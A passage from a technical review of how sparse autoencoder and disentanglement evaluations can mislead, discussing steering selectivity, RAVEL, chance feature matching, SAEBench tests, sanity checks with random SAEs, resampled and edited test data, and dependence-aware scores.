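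Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models, using a single control for each target. The control for gender was the person's profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on three models at the 1-point budget and on 12 at the 5-point budget. Profession is a demanding control because it correlates with gender, but the test would not detect damage to information about a person's age or nationality. They acknowledge that their measure covers only the controls they listed.

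### Steering one feature and moving several concepts

Steering changes a feature to influence the network's output, for example to make a language model write more positively. Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that look disentangled can be steered separately. They trained SAEs on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences that vary in four concepts, with two values each for voice and tense, three for sentiment and four for domain. Across training runs, they raised the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1, but kept the concepts independent in the 1,007 test sentences.

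The SAEs separated concepts well by the usual scores. DCI-D and informativeness were high for every type of SAE, and simple probes could predict the concepts from the features. Completeness was low, and for most types probe performance levelled off only at about ten features.

MCC was lower and depended on the method. Linear probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, but their MCC began to fall above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, kept a steady MCC even when the two values were completely correlated in training.

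Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. For each concept value, they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in training. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in value *j* after steering the feature for value *i*. Their two scores are

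$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \in O(i)} |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \in O(i)} |\Delta_{ji}|},$$

where $O(i)$ contains all the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is high if the feature moves little besides its own concept, and independence is high if the features for other concepts barely move this one. The table gives the mean over the concept values, with the best value in parentheses.

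| SAE type | Training correlation | Pythia selectivity | Pythia independence | Gemma selectivity | Gemma independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
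| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but it usually moved several others too. Top-K SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each input, had the highest mean selectivity in every condition. Raising the training correlation had no consistent effect on mean selectivity, which rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. This may be partly because only one pair of values was correlated, while the mean covers all 11.

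The side effects did not come from interactions between features. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change in log-odds almost equalled the sum of the changes from steering each one alone, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every condition. However, effects can be additive even when the features completely mix attributes. In a linear network, the effects of steering "lipstick plus male" and "lipstick minus male" are perfectly additive, although each feature changes both attributes. For the SSAEs, additivity is almost guaranteed, because the edit and the probes are both linear and both applied to the final layer.

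A feature can thus have a high disentanglement score and still work poorly for steering. DCI-D depends on which labels the feature helps to predict, while steering depends on how the changed activation affects the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input mostly differ from those that control it in the output. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output did not solve the problem, since it produced larger changes in the target but generally slightly lower selectivity.

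The strength of the edit could also contribute. Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only at five times the highest training activation, which is far outside the normal range. Weaker steering might have fewer side effects relative to its main effect, but the near-perfect additivity, which they tested at strengths from 0.1 to 5, makes a large difference less likely.

### Adding up side effects or averaging them

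The selectivity formula also affects how bad these results look. Its denominator sums the effects on the control concepts and leaves out the target concept, so the score isn't a proportion and can exceed 1. Each added control increases the denominator and lowers the score. If each of *n* side effects is a fraction *s* of the intended effect, selectivity is 1/(*ns*).

In this dataset, *n* is 9 for voice and tense, 8 for sentiment and 7 for domain, so the highest mean in the table, 0.84, corresponds to side effects of roughly 13 to 17 percent of the intended effect. The lowest mean, 0.25, corresponds to roughly 44 to 57 percent, which is poor whichever formula is used.

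Selectivity also depends on how many values each concept has. Anything that makes "passive" more likely makes "active" less likely, so the formula counts one change in voice twice. Dividing "domain" into eight topics instead of four would lower a tense feature's selectivity even if the model behaved the same. Noise also lowers selectivity, because random increases and decreases don't cancel out in absolute values.

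Averaging over the controls avoids the dependence on *n* when all side effects are equal, but it can hide a single large side effect. The table compares the two approaches, with the intended effect set to 1.

| Side effects | Number of controls | Selectivity (sum) | Average side effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every control | 9 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 on every control | 39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
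| 1 on one control, none elsewhere | 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 on one control, none elsewhere | 39 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With 39 controls, both the sum and the average of the side effects rank the feature with many small side effects below the one that changes a second concept as strongly as its own. The average also makes the latter feature appear to have almost no side effects.

Avitan and colleagues average the loss over five control attributes, so a method can lose 5 points on lipstick and still meet the 1-point limit if the other four are unharmed. If all 39 other attributes served as controls, the same limit would allow a loss of 39 points on lipstick alone.

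The largest side effect is the same for the short and the long list in both cases. In practice, though, it tends to rise as controls are added, because one of many noisy measurements will be high by chance. It is therefore most useful when reported alongside the full table of effects, which Mueller and colleagues show as heatmaps.

### Facts that depend on one another

For some controls, a side effect may even be the correct response. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find a feature for one attribute and change that attribute without changing the others. The benchmark uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

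The test swaps a feature's value between two inputs. While the language model Llama2-7B processes a question about the continent of Paris, the evaluator replaces the "continent" feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. After the same swap, a question about the language people speak in Paris should still give French. For an attribute *A* on a list of *K*, the scores are

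$$\text{Cause}(A) = \text{share of answers about } A \text{ that change to the new value},$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \text{share of answers about } B \text{ that stay correct},$$

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac12\left[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\right].$$

An edit that does nothing scores about 50 percent on this average, because its Cause is about 0 and its Iso is nearly 100 percent. On cities held out from training, SAE features scored 52.8 percent, with a Cause of 23.7 percent and an Iso of 81.9 percent, which is little better than no edit. Averaged over all five types of entity, they scored 48.6 percent.

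Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses such swaps to train a feature to change the target attribute, scored 62.1 percent on the held-out cities. MDAS, a version that also penalises changes to the other attributes, scored 73.4 percent. Its Cause score was lower than that of DAS (57.1 against 73.0), but its Iso score was much higher (89.8 against 51.3).

The list of attributes affects Iso because some facts imply others. If a swap moves Paris to Japan, a consistent model should also move it to Asia, and it might reasonably change the language to Japanese. RAVEL counts both changes as errors. A "country" feature that always changes the country, continent and language but leaves the other three facts alone would get an Iso of 3/5 and a score of 80 percent. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark of interpretability methods, keeps only country, continent and language from the city facts. Under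 RAVEL's formula, the same feature would get an Iso of 0 on that shorter list and a score of 50 percent, which is also the score for changing nothing.

The verbs are an extreme case. Their four attributes are definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person form, and it is unclear what it would mean to change a verb's past tense while keeping everything else the same. On verbs held out from training, DAS scored 51.8 percent and MDAS 49.5, whereas MDAS scored higher on cities. Without verbs, MDAS's overall lead on the benchmark would grow from 3.6 points to 5.2.

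Correlation alone is not enough to decide which controls matter. Huang and colleagues found that language and continent could be separated, but country and language were hard to separate, as one would expect, and so were latitude and longitude. Latitude and longitude were the least correlated of the pairs they compared when designing the benchmark, but both are numbers in the same format, and the model may handle them in similar ways. An evaluator who chose controls only by their correlation with the target, as Avitan and colleagues did, could easily miss such a pair.

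MDAS also has an advantage over the other methods because its training penalises changes to the same attributes that Iso later checks. The benchmark holds out cities in one setting and question templates in the other, but never a whole attribute, so MDAS may have learned to preserve only the listed attributes. One test would be to swap the country of Paris and ask which river runs through it.

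## Matching thousands of dictionary features to a few labels

An SAE can have 65,000 features or more, while the labelled tests cover a few dozen concepts. Most features have no matching label, so evaluators search for the few that best fit the labels and score only those. This search alone can raise the score, because with enough features, some will fit any label by chance.

### How well the best random feature fits

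Suppose *m* features are pure noise, and an evaluator measures their correlations with a label on *n* samples. The measured correlations are roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. The chance that a given one exceeds *t* in absolute size is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so about $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ features exceed it. The best feature lies near the value of *t* at which this number falls to 1:

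$$m\,e^{-nt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

Joshi and colleagues derive the same floor from the statistics of extreme values. MCC averages each label's best match, so noise has an MCC of about *t* when features far outnumber labels.

| Noise features | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
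| 65,536 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The floor depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of features. Increasing the features from 1,000 to 65,536 raises it by about a quarter, as much as discarding 40 percent of the samples would.

Joshi and colleagues measured a much higher floor. Pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 with half as many features as samples and as many labels as features. They conclude that the ratio *m*/*n* determines how much MCC is inflated, and that MCC is unreliable when this ratio exceeds 0.1.

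The formula doesn't support that rule. It depends on ln(*m*)/*n*, and when *m* is half of *n* it never exceeds 0.61. The paper lists a predicted value of 0.48, which corresponds to ten features and twenty samples, next to the measured 0.83. It attributes the gap partly to heavy tails in small samples, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so its tails are lighter than those of the normal curve. Something besides selection probably contributed. For instance, if the evaluation had first fitted a regression to the same samples, noise would have reached a correlation of about √(*m*/*n*), or 0.71, and the ratio *m*/*n* would matter. The paper mentions no such step, so this is a guess. Scoring 65,536 SAE features on 10,000 samples breaks the rule by a wide margin, yet the formula puts the floor at only 0.05.

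The formula fails for features that rarely fire. Suppose a label applies to five of 1,000 examples, and 65,536 unrelated features each fire on five examples too. About 13 of those features will fire on two of the label's five examples by chance, which gives them a correlation of 0.40 instead of the 0.15 in the table. Labels for rare concepts are therefore much easier to match by chance than balanced ones.

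These lucky matches disappear if the evaluator picks the feature on one set of examples and scores it on another. Joshi and colleagues scored the regression on examples that were not used to fit it, so R² stayed near zero for noise in every setting they tested.

### Luck that more data does not remove

A random feature computed from a network's activations is a random mixture of whatever the activations encode, and some mixtures happen to lie close to a labelled attribute. That alignment is real, so it also holds on new examples. In a space with *D* dimensions, the best of *m* random directions has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2\ln m/D}$ with any given direction. This is the earlier formula with dimensions in place of samples, so collecting more samples doesn't lower the similarity.

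The effect may explain a result from Joshi and colleagues, who gave a representation more features than factors. Each feature was a linear mixture of five independent factors. As the number of features per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the features were still mixtures. If the mixtures point in random directions, the best of seven or eight features has a correlation of about 0.68 with a given factor, and the best of fifty has a correlation of about 0.88. A regressor such as lasso can put most of its weight on the few features that happen to match the factors best. Because DCI-D weights features by their importance, the score then describes those few features rather than the whole dictionary.

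MCC can also be too low when a network spreads each factor over several features of its own. In one of the constructions, two features encode the sine and cosine of a factor. MCC was about 0.85 with two features per factor and 0.65 with ten, even though no feature mixed factors and the features together determined every factor. DCI-D stayed near 1. By the calculation above, fifty random mixtures would get an MCC of about 0.88, higher than the unmixed features.

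Neither problem was serious at moderate sizes. With 20 factors and two features per factor, all the main scores still separated mixed features from clean ones. Exact copies caused no trouble at any size.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE scores when part of it never learns. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

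- **Frozen decoder:** the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction stays random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide what each feature responds to, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK, an SAE type that limits the number of active features across a batch, here to an average of 160 per input. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five SAE features. Guessing has an accuracy of 0.5.

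| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the trained SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one.

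Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best restricted version for each test, and no single version matches on all of them. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Outside layer 12, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, about what an edit that changes nothing would get, so matching them there is little evidence that a restricted version works as well.

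The restricted versions are also less random than their names suggest. Probing uses only the encoder's output, and two of the three versions have a freely trained encoder. In the soft-frozen version, a direction's cosine similarity to its starting position can fall to 0.8. At that limit, the starting position fixes 64 percent of the direction's squared length, and training can point the remaining part anywhere. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of being close enough for any of the 73,728 directions to reach. This rules out an exact match, but a soft-frozen direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature it was not near at the start. Raising the limit to 0.95 gives the directions much less room to move, and single-feature probing then scored 0.64 and RAVEL 0.68.

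The frozen encoder is the relevant version for chance matching because what its features respond to really is random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its probing score to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. But the test uses held-out examples, so luck in the sample can't explain the score, and the random features must carry real information about the concepts.

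It isn't clear that the number of random features matters much, either. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 when they probed the same layer's 2,304 activations directly, without an SAE. The 73,728 random mixtures of those activations did no better. Korznikov and colleagues could have tested their explanation by varying the dictionary size, but they didn't.

Their synthetic experiment avoids the problem of incomplete labels because they knew every true feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each input. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. A true feature counted as recovered if a learned feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it, while random directions would reach at most about 0.4. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 percent of the variance but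 recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9 percent.

When some features were much rarer than others, down to about one input in 300,000, all four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance. Top-K recovered 43 percent of the features. The others recovered between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Reference labels that cover only common concepts would therefore make SAEs like these look far better than they are. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the synthetic features occur independently and Top-K's advantage did not reappear on real activations.

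### Three labelled tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, includes three tests that match SAE features to labels on ordinary text. The simplest is *k*-sparse probing. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets, and their labels are a person's profession, the category and sentiment of a product review, the language of a text, the programming language of a file, and the topic of a news article. For each task, the evaluator

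1. averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text,
2. picks the *k* features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples,
3. trains a classifier on those features with 4,000 texts, and
4. reports its accuracy on 1,000 others.

With *k* = 1, the test examines at most 35 features of an SAE that may have 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that labelled tests cover only a fraction of the dictionary.

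Spurious correlation removal (SCR) needs a pair of labels, such as profession and gender. The evaluator trains a profession probe on biased data, for example only male doctors and women with other jobs, so that the probe can rely on gender. The next step is to find the *N* features whose average activation differs most between men and women and set them to zero. If those features isolate gender, the probe should now do better on test data where profession and gender are independent. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

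$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If the biased probe gets 60 percent, the fair one 95, and removal raises the biased one to 67, SCR is 0.2. The full test has eight sub-tasks from two datasets, half of them based on the biographies.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several labels from one category, such as four professions. The evaluator trains a probe for each profession, finds the *N* features whose removal most damages one of the probes, and sets them to zero. TPP is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three, so it measures side effects only on the other professions.

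### Chanin's three checks

Chanin audited these and other tests in SAEBench. He included sae-probes, a later variant of sparse probing that has 113 tasks and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

He began by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The features stay fixed, so any spread in the scores comes from the test. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. Because the standard deviation of one run is estimated from only five runs, two SAEs' scores must differ by about 3.93 times that estimate before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level.

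| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

Another check measured TPP and SCR as four SAEs trained. TPP fell for all four when the test removed 50 or more features. SCR fell for two of them even with ten removed, which is the usual setting. Chanin treats this as a clear sign of a bad test. That argument assumes that training improves the features, which calls for caution because the synthetic results of Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can reconstruct well and still recover few true features.

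The same runs showed how well the tests distinguish SAEs. For sae-probes, the spread between the four SAEs was 5.4 to 6.6 times the fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 14.2 for reconstruction error. On four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times, only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. With SCR at the usual setting, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

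Chanin ran the remaining check on his 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations. The table gives the rank correlation between test score and true quality.

| Test | 10 features removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, labels within the SAE's reach | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, labels outside its reach | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last row was meant as a negative control. It uses true features so rare that an SAE of this size should not represent them, yet TPP tracked quality better on them than on features the SAE could learn. SCR did reasonably well with ten features removed, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

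Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and finds sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. But his synthetic results are for ordinary sparse probing, so they support sae-probes only indirectly.

The rejected tests also do one thing better. Chanin made two damaged versions of a trained SAE with 16,384 features, one with the decoder directions shuffled among the features and one with random weights and the same sparsity.

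| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 features | sae-probes, 5 features | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Probing can't detect the shuffle, because it ignores the decoder. Its null baseline is also high: random weights lower the score by only 0.11 in ordinary probing, close to the gap of 0.12 that Korznikov and colleagues found with a frozen encoder. SCR and TPP both drop to zero for the two damaged SAEs, but the evidence from TPP is weaker because its score for the trained SAE varied by 0.029 between runs. SCR can therefore show that an SAE is broken, even if it's a poor way to choose between two that work.

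### Labels, noise or selection

The spread between random seeds is noise in the test, since the SAE and the list of tasks stay the same. So a small spread doesn't show that the labels are well chosen. The SAEs might rank differently on another set of 113 tasks, and repeating the test with new seeds would not reveal this.

Label choice can't explain why SCR changes sign either, because the labels stay the same while the number of removed features grows. How the test selects features is a more likely cause. A good SAE may hold the unwanted attribute in one or two features, but the test removes 500. The rest are selected because of weak or accidental differences, and the probe may need some of them. An SAE that spreads the attribute over many features would lose less.

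The clearest effect of labels is in Chanin's synthetic probing test. With the same SAEs and procedure, probes with 16 features tracked true quality much better on combined labels than on single-feature labels.

The sae-probes variant has more tasks than ordinary sparse probing and a better-tuned classifier, so comparing them doesn't show which change made it more reliable. Running the new classifier on the old 35 tasks would show this. Chanin also repeated the SCR test on three altered versions of the synthetic data, and the rank correlation between SCR scores and quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too wide to be explained by noise in the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard error of about 0.5, so the range could be mostly due to chance.

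The high probing scores of random features could come from the large number of features to choose from or from the easiness of the labels. A text's language or topic affects so many of its words that a random mixture of activations may well pick it up. Narrower concepts might show a much larger gap between trained and random SAEs. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations, which would require varying the size of the random dictionary and the difficulty of the labels independently.

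## Ways to correct the bias while keeping the labels

Many of the errors described so far come from test data in which labels occur together, or from scores that don't account for this. An evaluator can change the data or the score and keep the labels.

### Test data in which the labels vary independently

The most direct remedy is a test set in which the attributes are uncorrelated. If a program draws the images, the evaluator can have it draw every combination of attributes equally often. An evaluator working with photographs has to drop images of the common combinations or give more weight to the rare ones.

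*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how correlated test data can favour the wrong features. Two factors have a correlation of 0.8, and the network receives a noisy measurement of each. A regression that mixes the two measurements explains 91.9 percent of the factors' variance, and one that keeps them separate explains 90.9 percent. Mixing helps because each measurement makes up for some of the noise in the other. On data with independent factors, the mixed regression drops to 87.6 percent, while the separate one stays at 90.9 percent.

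They found the same pattern on CelebA with "male" and "smiling". They left out photographs to raise the correlation between these labels to 0.8 in the training data, which had 10,260 labelled images, and then compared three ways of training an encoder. The table gives each method's disentanglement scores on independent test data and its error rates for label combinations that were common or rare in training.

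| Training objective | DCI-D | MIG | Errors, common combinations | Errors, rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each label | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4–5% | 33–49% |
| Also remove all shared information | 0.60 | 0.46 | 24–28% | 11–26% |
| Also remove shared information that the labels don't account for | 0.81 | 0.67 | 9% | 19–25% |

If nine in ten test images show a common combination, the plain encoder makes errors on about 8 percent and the third encoder on about 10 percent. If all four combinations are equally common, the rates are about 23 and 16 percent, so the ranking reverses. However, decorrelating the test data doesn't help if the score doesn't respond to mixing. Two older scores rated all three encoders at or near the maximum of 1, even on the independent test data.

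In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) also trained networks on correlated versions of Shapes3D but scored them on the full dataset, where the factors are independent, because it was unclear whether any of the common scores worked on correlated data. They could not do this for CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, because nobody knows the factors that generated real photographs. For CUB they reported no DCI score and compared the discovered concepts with the annotated attributes by rank correlation.

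### How rare combinations limit resampling

For two balanced yes-or-no labels with correlation *r*, each rare combination makes up (1 − *r*)/4 of the *n* images. Dropping images until all four combinations are equally common leaves *n*(1 − *r*). Weighting keeps every image, but the rare ones then count for so much that the test is only as precise as one with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(1-r^2)$$

independent images. For 1,000 photographs and a correlation of 0.78, dropping leaves 220 images and weighting is worth about 390. CelebA has only about three faces with a mustache and no "male" label, so a balanced test of those two labels would have about 12 photographs, out of more than 200,000. Balancing many labels at once is harder still, because ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations.

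Resampling also magnifies annotation errors. If annotators mislabel lipstick in 2 percent of the photographs, about 18 ordinary images in the set of 1,000 will look like exceptions, alongside about 108 real ones, so 14 percent of the apparent exceptions will be mistakes. A perfect lipstick feature would disagree with the labels on 2 percent of the original photographs but on 7 percent of the balanced set.

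The exceptions may also be unusual in other ways. For example, many of the men with lipstick could be stage performers, and balancing gender and lipstick does not correct for stage lighting.

Unlimited data does not fully solve the problem. The SCR test, which removes a spurious attribute from a biased probe, needs examples that have both that attribute and the one the probe is meant to detect. Chanin could generate as many synthetic activations as he wanted, but he still had to restrict the test to the most common quarter of the features because the others were active too rarely to occur together.

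### Changing one attribute at a time

When the photographs contain too few exceptions, an evaluator can create more exceptions by editing images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image editor to create pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute. For the synCUB dataset, they gave the editor a bird photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. This produced 2,933 usable pairs for 43 attributes. For the synCOCO dataset, they used the editor to remove one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from everyday scenes, which produced 2,534 pairs.

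They used the pairs to test SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. Before the test, they matched features to labels on ordinary photographs:

1. Record which photographs activate each feature and ignore how strongly.
2. Choose the feature that best matches the label, using a version of F1 that favours precision over recall.
3. Set aside the photographs that this feature covers, and choose the feature that best matches the label on the rest.
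4. Treat the label as detected if any chosen feature is active. Stop after three features, or earlier if another one would not raise F1.

Matching several features to one label corrects the false negatives caused by feature splitting. For example, separate features for lowercase "l" and capital "L" can be matched together to the label "starts with L".

The extra freedom also makes chance matches more likely. The matching scores of an untrained SAE rose with dictionary size for both encoders and both sets of photographs. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one.

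For the edited pairs, they compute the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the features matched to the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where the editor only removes things. An untrained SAE scored close to zero on both, as expected, because random switches on and off cancel out.

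TAPAScore doesn't penalise a feature that also responds to other attributes, so Klotz and colleagues measured this separately. Features matched to unedited attributes changed state in 12 percent of cases on synCOCO and 21 percent on synCUB. They call this low, but 21 percent seems high for unedited attributes. If the check covered all 312 of CUB's attributes, about 65 would appear to change with each edit. Some of these changes may come from the editor, and others from attributes that share a feature, such as a yellow head and a yellow throat. Running the same check on an untrained SAE would show how much of the effect is noise, but the paper gives results only for trained ones.

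The edits are imperfect as well. People checked every synCOCO pair but only the synCUB pairs that an automatic check had flagged. In a blind sample of unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7 percent, so about a tenth of the unreviewed pairs may be faulty. Results for single labels are also noisy. synCOCO has about 32 pairs per object category, so the margin of error for one category can reach 17 percentage points.

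Klotz and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of moderate size work best. The clearest support comes from Top-K SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for bird photographs. Their matching scores rose up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, TAPAScore also fell at large sizes for three of the four SAE types, but Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 features. On birds, however, JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each feature, stayed fairly stable. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on birds at the largest sizes.

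The small training set could explain part of the decline. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, and for two SAE types the reconstruction error on test images grew with dictionary size, which suggests overfitting. The finding may therefore not apply to language-model SAEs, which train on far more data.

For birds, SAEs whose features matched the labels better on ordinary photographs also responded better to edits. For everyday scenes, however, the many-to-one matching score had almost no correlation with TAPAScore, which measures the response to edits. One feature matched to "sports ball" shows how this can happen. The four photographs that activated it most strongly all had to do with tennis, but one showed no ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph would test whether the feature responds to the ball or to the rest of the scene.

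### Scores that allow for dependence

If neither resampling nor editing is practical, the evaluator can correct the score instead. The dependency-aware MIG does this by division, which still leaves some mixed features ahead of separate ones. Impurity scores instead subtract what the labels already reveal about each other. For *K* labels with one feature assigned to each, the oracle impurity score is

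$$\text{impurity} = \frac{2}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-B_{ij})^2},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC with which feature *i* detects label *j*, and $B_{ij}$ is the AUROC with which label *i* itself detects label *j*. Lower is better. The table applies it to the three pairs of features from the earlier experiments with two yes-or-no labels.

| Features | Impurity, *r* = 0 | Impurity, *r* = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
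| Separate | 0 | 0 |
| Half-mixed | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Sum and difference | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the false negative, since separate features now get a perfect score at any correlation and mixed pairs never score higher. It removes only part of the false positive, since the half-mixed pair still looks cleaner when the labels are correlated than when they aren't. At *r* = 0.78, predicting one label from the other gives an AUROC of 0.89, so mixing can raise the AUROC by at most 0.11.

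T-MEX, the conditional test of Yao and colleagues, doesn't have this ceiling because it holds the other labels fixed and counts each unexpected result as an error. With enough data, the separate pair gets 0 errors and each of the two mixed pairs gets 2, whether or not the labels are correlated.

How much data is enough depends on the correlation. Suppose a feature equals $y_1 + \varepsilon y_2$ plus noise with standard deviation σ, and a linear regression estimates the contamination ε. The standard error of the estimate is

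$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-r^2)}},$$

which contains the same effective sample size as weighting. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a test at the 5 percent level needs about 200 examples to detect the contamination four times out of five if the labels are independent. It needs 500 at a correlation of 0.78, 2,000 at 0.95 and almost 10,000 at 0.99.

The number of errors is a poor measure of their size. A large sample can cause a trivial leak to be counted as an error, and a small sample can miss a serious one, so the estimated ε is worth reporting too.

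Annotation errors are a bigger problem because more data doesn't help. With the earlier 2 percent error rate, a perfect lipstick feature differs from the label for 14 percent of the men labeled "wearing lipstick" but only 0.3 percent of the women with that label. So among people with this label, the feature still carries information about gender, and a large enough test would wrongly indicate that it mixes lipstick with gender.

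### Synthetic data with every feature labelled

None of these corrections can account for an attribute that nobody has labelled. To get a complete list, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Chanin's test of 35 SAEs used this benchmark. The construction has four steps:

1. **Superposition.** Give each feature a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. There are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so on average a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.
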